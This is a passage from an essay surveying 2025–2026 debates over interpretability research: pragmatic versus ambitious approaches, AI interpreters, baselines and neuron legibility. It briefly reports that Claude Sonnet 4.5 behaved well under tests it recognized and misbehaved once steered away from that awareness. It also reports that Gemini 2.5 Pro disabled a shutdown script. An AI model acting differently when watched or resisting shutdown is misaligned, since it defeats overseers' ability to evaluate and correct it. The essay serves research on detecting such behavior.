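Four days before Gao's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced that it was giving up complete reverse engineering as its goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommend choosing a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finding a task on today's models that tracks it, and trying the simplest methods first. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misconduct at all, because the model had become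 much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers steered it away from this awareness by subtracting a direction taken from a single pair of prompts, and saw misconduct in about 8 percent of cases. Sparse autoencoders, which many people had hoped would supply better directions for steering, did not beat this. (The subtraction might itself have caused the misconduct, which Nanda's team considers unlikely.)

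Some of the team's successes needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its chain of thought, suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown came first. After that the model always complied, and the researchers did not investigate further.

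The team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders also shaped its view. It worked on them for much of 2024 and spent the first half of the year measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations. It learned little from this because nobody could say what a smaller error was useful for. Tests on practical tasks were more informative, showing that autoencoders helped when researchers didn't know what they were looking for but performed worse than probes and steering when they did. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda called the new approach "not a silver bullet" and described the hope of ruling out deception by reverse engineering a whole model as narrow. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview, Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

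The practical disagreement between Nanda's team and Gao is about how to judge ambitious work. Nanda's team would judge it, like everything else, by what it achieves on tasks, while Gao would judge it by how strict a test of understanding it can pass. Nanda's team also wants most research to produce useful results within about ten years.

### Training an AI to do the interpreting

Steinhardt thinks that full reverse engineering is indirect and may be impossible, and that the pragmatic approach puts too little emphasis on how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. Steinhardt would instead train an AI to understand the network, using tasks it can do well only by learning about the network's internal structure, such as predicting what an intervention will do or finding the neurons that switch a behavior on or off. With enough data, this AI could become better at these tasks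 than any person. Developers would then make it express what it has learned in a form that people can read.

Predictive Concept Decoders represents a model's activations as a short list of concepts. Steinhardt suggests that logical formulas might preserve more structure, and that training could reward an interpretability assistant when its answers help a person make correct predictions. On this view, researchers should value sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the network's real parts.

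This approach is appealing because more data and computing power should improve the assistant, which isn't true of a person with a circuit diagram. But any complete understanding stays in the assistant, and the reader gets only what fits through the bottleneck. The choice of training task also matters a great deal, because a LatentQA decoder could do well just by recovering the prompt, as Li and colleagues found. The effect of switching off a particular neuron is much harder to guess from the prompt alone, so predicting the effects of interventions seems a better training task.

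### Starting from the whole

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends studying large models from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons and learning to strengthen or weaken them, an approach called representation engineering. It compares large models to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Another argument is that models often keep much the same behavior after someone removes whole layers, which suggests that studying single parts reveals little.

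The article also cites the record of bottom-up work, whose returns it calls "roughly nonexistent". In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled a specific task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers that interpretability has produced improvements. In 2013, for example, a new way of attributing an image classifier's output to its input helped researchers build a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to new model designs. These improvements are real, but they made models more capable, while the AI Frontiers article is about safety.

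In practice, AI Frontiers' position is close to the pragmatic one. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is the kind of pattern that AI Frontiers recommends studying. The pragmatic approach is broader because it also includes black-box methods, such as prompting and reading the chain of thought. The main disagreement is over reverse engineering. Nanda's team regards it as one bet among several, while AI Frontiers advises everyone to assume it will fail.

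### Does an explanation have to be short?

AI Frontiers argues that people can use an explanation only if they can hold it in mind, which limits it to perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte of text. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and one terabyte is a billion kilobytes. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, a vastly smaller model could do the same job.

This is a good argument against summarizing a whole model, but a single behavior can have a short explanation even in an enormous model. One example is "Gemma misread the function because of its parameter names."

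A commenter on Gao's essay extends the argument to a person who needs only to answer any one question about a model, given plenty of time. To be certain of the answer, the person must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it, which again requires all the detail. If the person settles for strong evidence, backup heads and similar complications make even that hard to get, and the project no longer looks very different from the pragmatic one. So the limits of human memory are a bigger obstacle to ruling things out than to explaining what happened. Steinhardt and the Alignment Research Center try to get around those limits by letting a program hold the details.

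AI Frontiers also argues that shortening an explanation discards the unusual cases, where the risks often are. This seems right, but it counts against the top-down approach as well, because a single direction for "honesty" leaves out even more of the unusual cases than a circuit does.

### How much does an explanation have to cover?

Before the pragmatic turn, Nanda defended a more hopeful view in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, and much of the argument was about how complete an explanation must be. One way to measure this is to substitute the explanation for the part of the model it explains and see how much performance survives:

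share explained = (L₀ − Lₑ) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's loss, Lₑ is its loss with the explanation substituted, and L₀ is the loss of a crude baseline that uses only how common each word is. Suppose L₀ is 6 and L is 2. If Lₑ is 2.08, the explanation's share is (6 − 2.08)/(6 − 2), or 98 percent.

A skeptic in the dialogue pointed out that small, old models already get most of the way from the baseline to GPT-4, because most of the gain comes from simple things like grammar. By the skeptic's rough estimate, losing 2 percent would take GPT-4 back to the level of GPT-3.5. Even an explanation that covers 90 percent might therefore describe only abilities that were never dangerous, so the skeptic wanted about 99 percent.

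Nanda replied that the gap between the two models probably comes from a few crucial places where only the larger one gets the answer right, and that explaining the gist of an important part can be enough. This is plausible, but if he is right, an average score can't show whether an explanation covers those places. His best example was one attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. The explanation recovered 77 percent of the head's effect, and a more exact version recovered 30 to 40 percent. He conceded that he would be notably less optimistic if the field needed 99 percent.

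Nanda later kept half of this view. His team now thinks that networks have some legible structure, which reveals the main factors behind a behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have made little progress in understanding. The Sonnet audit supports the claim that partial knowledge is useful, since a crude direction was enough to change the model's behavior, but it does not help show that a model contains nothing else of concern.

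### Who does the work

Gao says that a person can often fully understand one of the sparse models' circuits in a day. At that pace, a million circuits would take about 4,000 working years. Hand analysis can't keep up with large models, but this objection is weaker than it used to be because people on every side now expect AI to do much of the work. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 forecast, gives a two-in-three chance that AI will automate interpretability research between 2027 and 2030, through training against measures of practical success.

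Cheaper labor doesn't remove every obstacle. Nanda's team sees no evidence that training models to be interpretable will become cheap enough for the largest ones. A language model can group the features in an attribution graph for a few cents, but it can't recover what the graph's error nodes leave unexplained.

AI investigators have so far helped description more than mechanism, but it is less clear whether better ones will do the same. The best tools in AuditBench needed only black-box access, and CHIVE finds the causes of odd behavior with little effort by editing prompts. An investigator can also use such methods on any model it can talk to. But automation could save more labor in tracing circuits, since description already took little. Interventions also provide an automatic check on each guess, which an AI needs to improve by trial and error. Language models' labels for the neurons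 in the Dallas circuit already predict the effects of interventions better than a human expert's labels do. Description's early lead may therefore reflect which tools are ready today, and it would be a mistake to base a ten-year research plan on it.

### Judging new methods against simple ones

Critics of the pragmatic approach say it will leave too little support for research whose benefits come later. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh distinguishes work that improves understanding from work that improves a chosen measure. Methods that use a model's internals require extra resources, but they are judged on the same measure as black-box methods that don't. The projects that continue are the ones that do best on that measure, even if others taught people more. Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, which may improve neither understanding nor the chosen measure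 because they trace no mechanism and can confabulate.

A commenter on the pragmatic essay, whom others call Richard, doubts that anyone can plan a breakthrough by working backward from its benefits. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a similar case with a story about glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed the Venetian senate distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau considers detecting lying models worthwhile, but ranks helping people understand and learn from AI above it. He mainly argues for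 a third aim, the scientific study of what thinking is. When a reader objected that Galileo had long been wrestling with the great questions of his time, Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is a better guide because it supports curiosity that starts from a question.

Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests exploring for about two weeks, then looking for a task that confirms the insight, even if that task is chosen afterward. Two weeks is very short for basic science, though the team allows for exceptions.

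The critics are right that a method can do worse than a simple baseline today and still be worth developing. That justifies continued funding, but researchers still need to make the comparison. Without baselines, nobody would have learned that three activation-reading tools added nothing beyond the transcript when Karvonen and colleagues tested them. The skeptic in the earlier dialogue proposed a sensible compromise based on industrial policy, in which a government supports an industry before it can compete. Researchers would support mechanistic work while it trails the baselines, but still expect it to beat them eventually.

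The comparison should also resemble the conditions in which people will need the method. Another commenter points out that prefilling a model's reply may draw out secrets partly because current models don't guard against it. One could train a model organism to guard against prefilling, then compare prefilling with white-box tools on that model.

### Explanations of nothing

Baselines also protect against explanations that are readable but unfounded. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical tests that some succeeded by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise give plausible explanations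 of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing for an explanation to describe.

Some researchers recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. One easy control is to run an interpretability tool on a random network. AI Frontiers describes a case where this kind of control exposed a problem with saliency maps, which are images meant to highlight the parts of a picture a classifier relied on. Some of the maps barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the classifier.

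Researchers on every side of the dispute can be fooled, including those who trace circuits, because causal tests can mislead too. Steinhardt's approach carries a particular risk because it trains for readable answers, and people may trust a fluent answer more than they should.

### A change of mind in 2026

The most prominent change of position in 2026 was toward optimism about understanding mechanisms. Nick Cammarata, who helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI and now works at the startup Goodfire, had long doubted that anyone would understand networks in detail, but in October he published a long essay arguing that people would.

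The old pessimism came largely from superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described resolving superposition as the focus of work on the field's foundations. Resolving it was also the main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

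In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that he and others misread this evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and came to detect others related to it. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When he fixed some flaws in InceptionV1's design, without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

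For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in an older model were interpretable. If he is right, researchers can study networks directly and have AI agents run the experiments. Work by Arora and colleagues on circuits made of ordinary neurons independently supports part of his view.

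Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives outsiders a false impression of the field, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Meanwhile, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

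Hilton's and Cammarata's figures conflict less than they appear to, because Cammarata counts neurons that a person can label, and labeling neurons falls far short of explaining how thousands of them produce an answer. He also warns that his percentages depend on what counts as one job. Gao's first test, which replaces the neurons with guesses based on their descriptions, would be a fairer measure. Paulo and Belrose tried to run a single layer on its labels and failed, which shows how demanding that test is.
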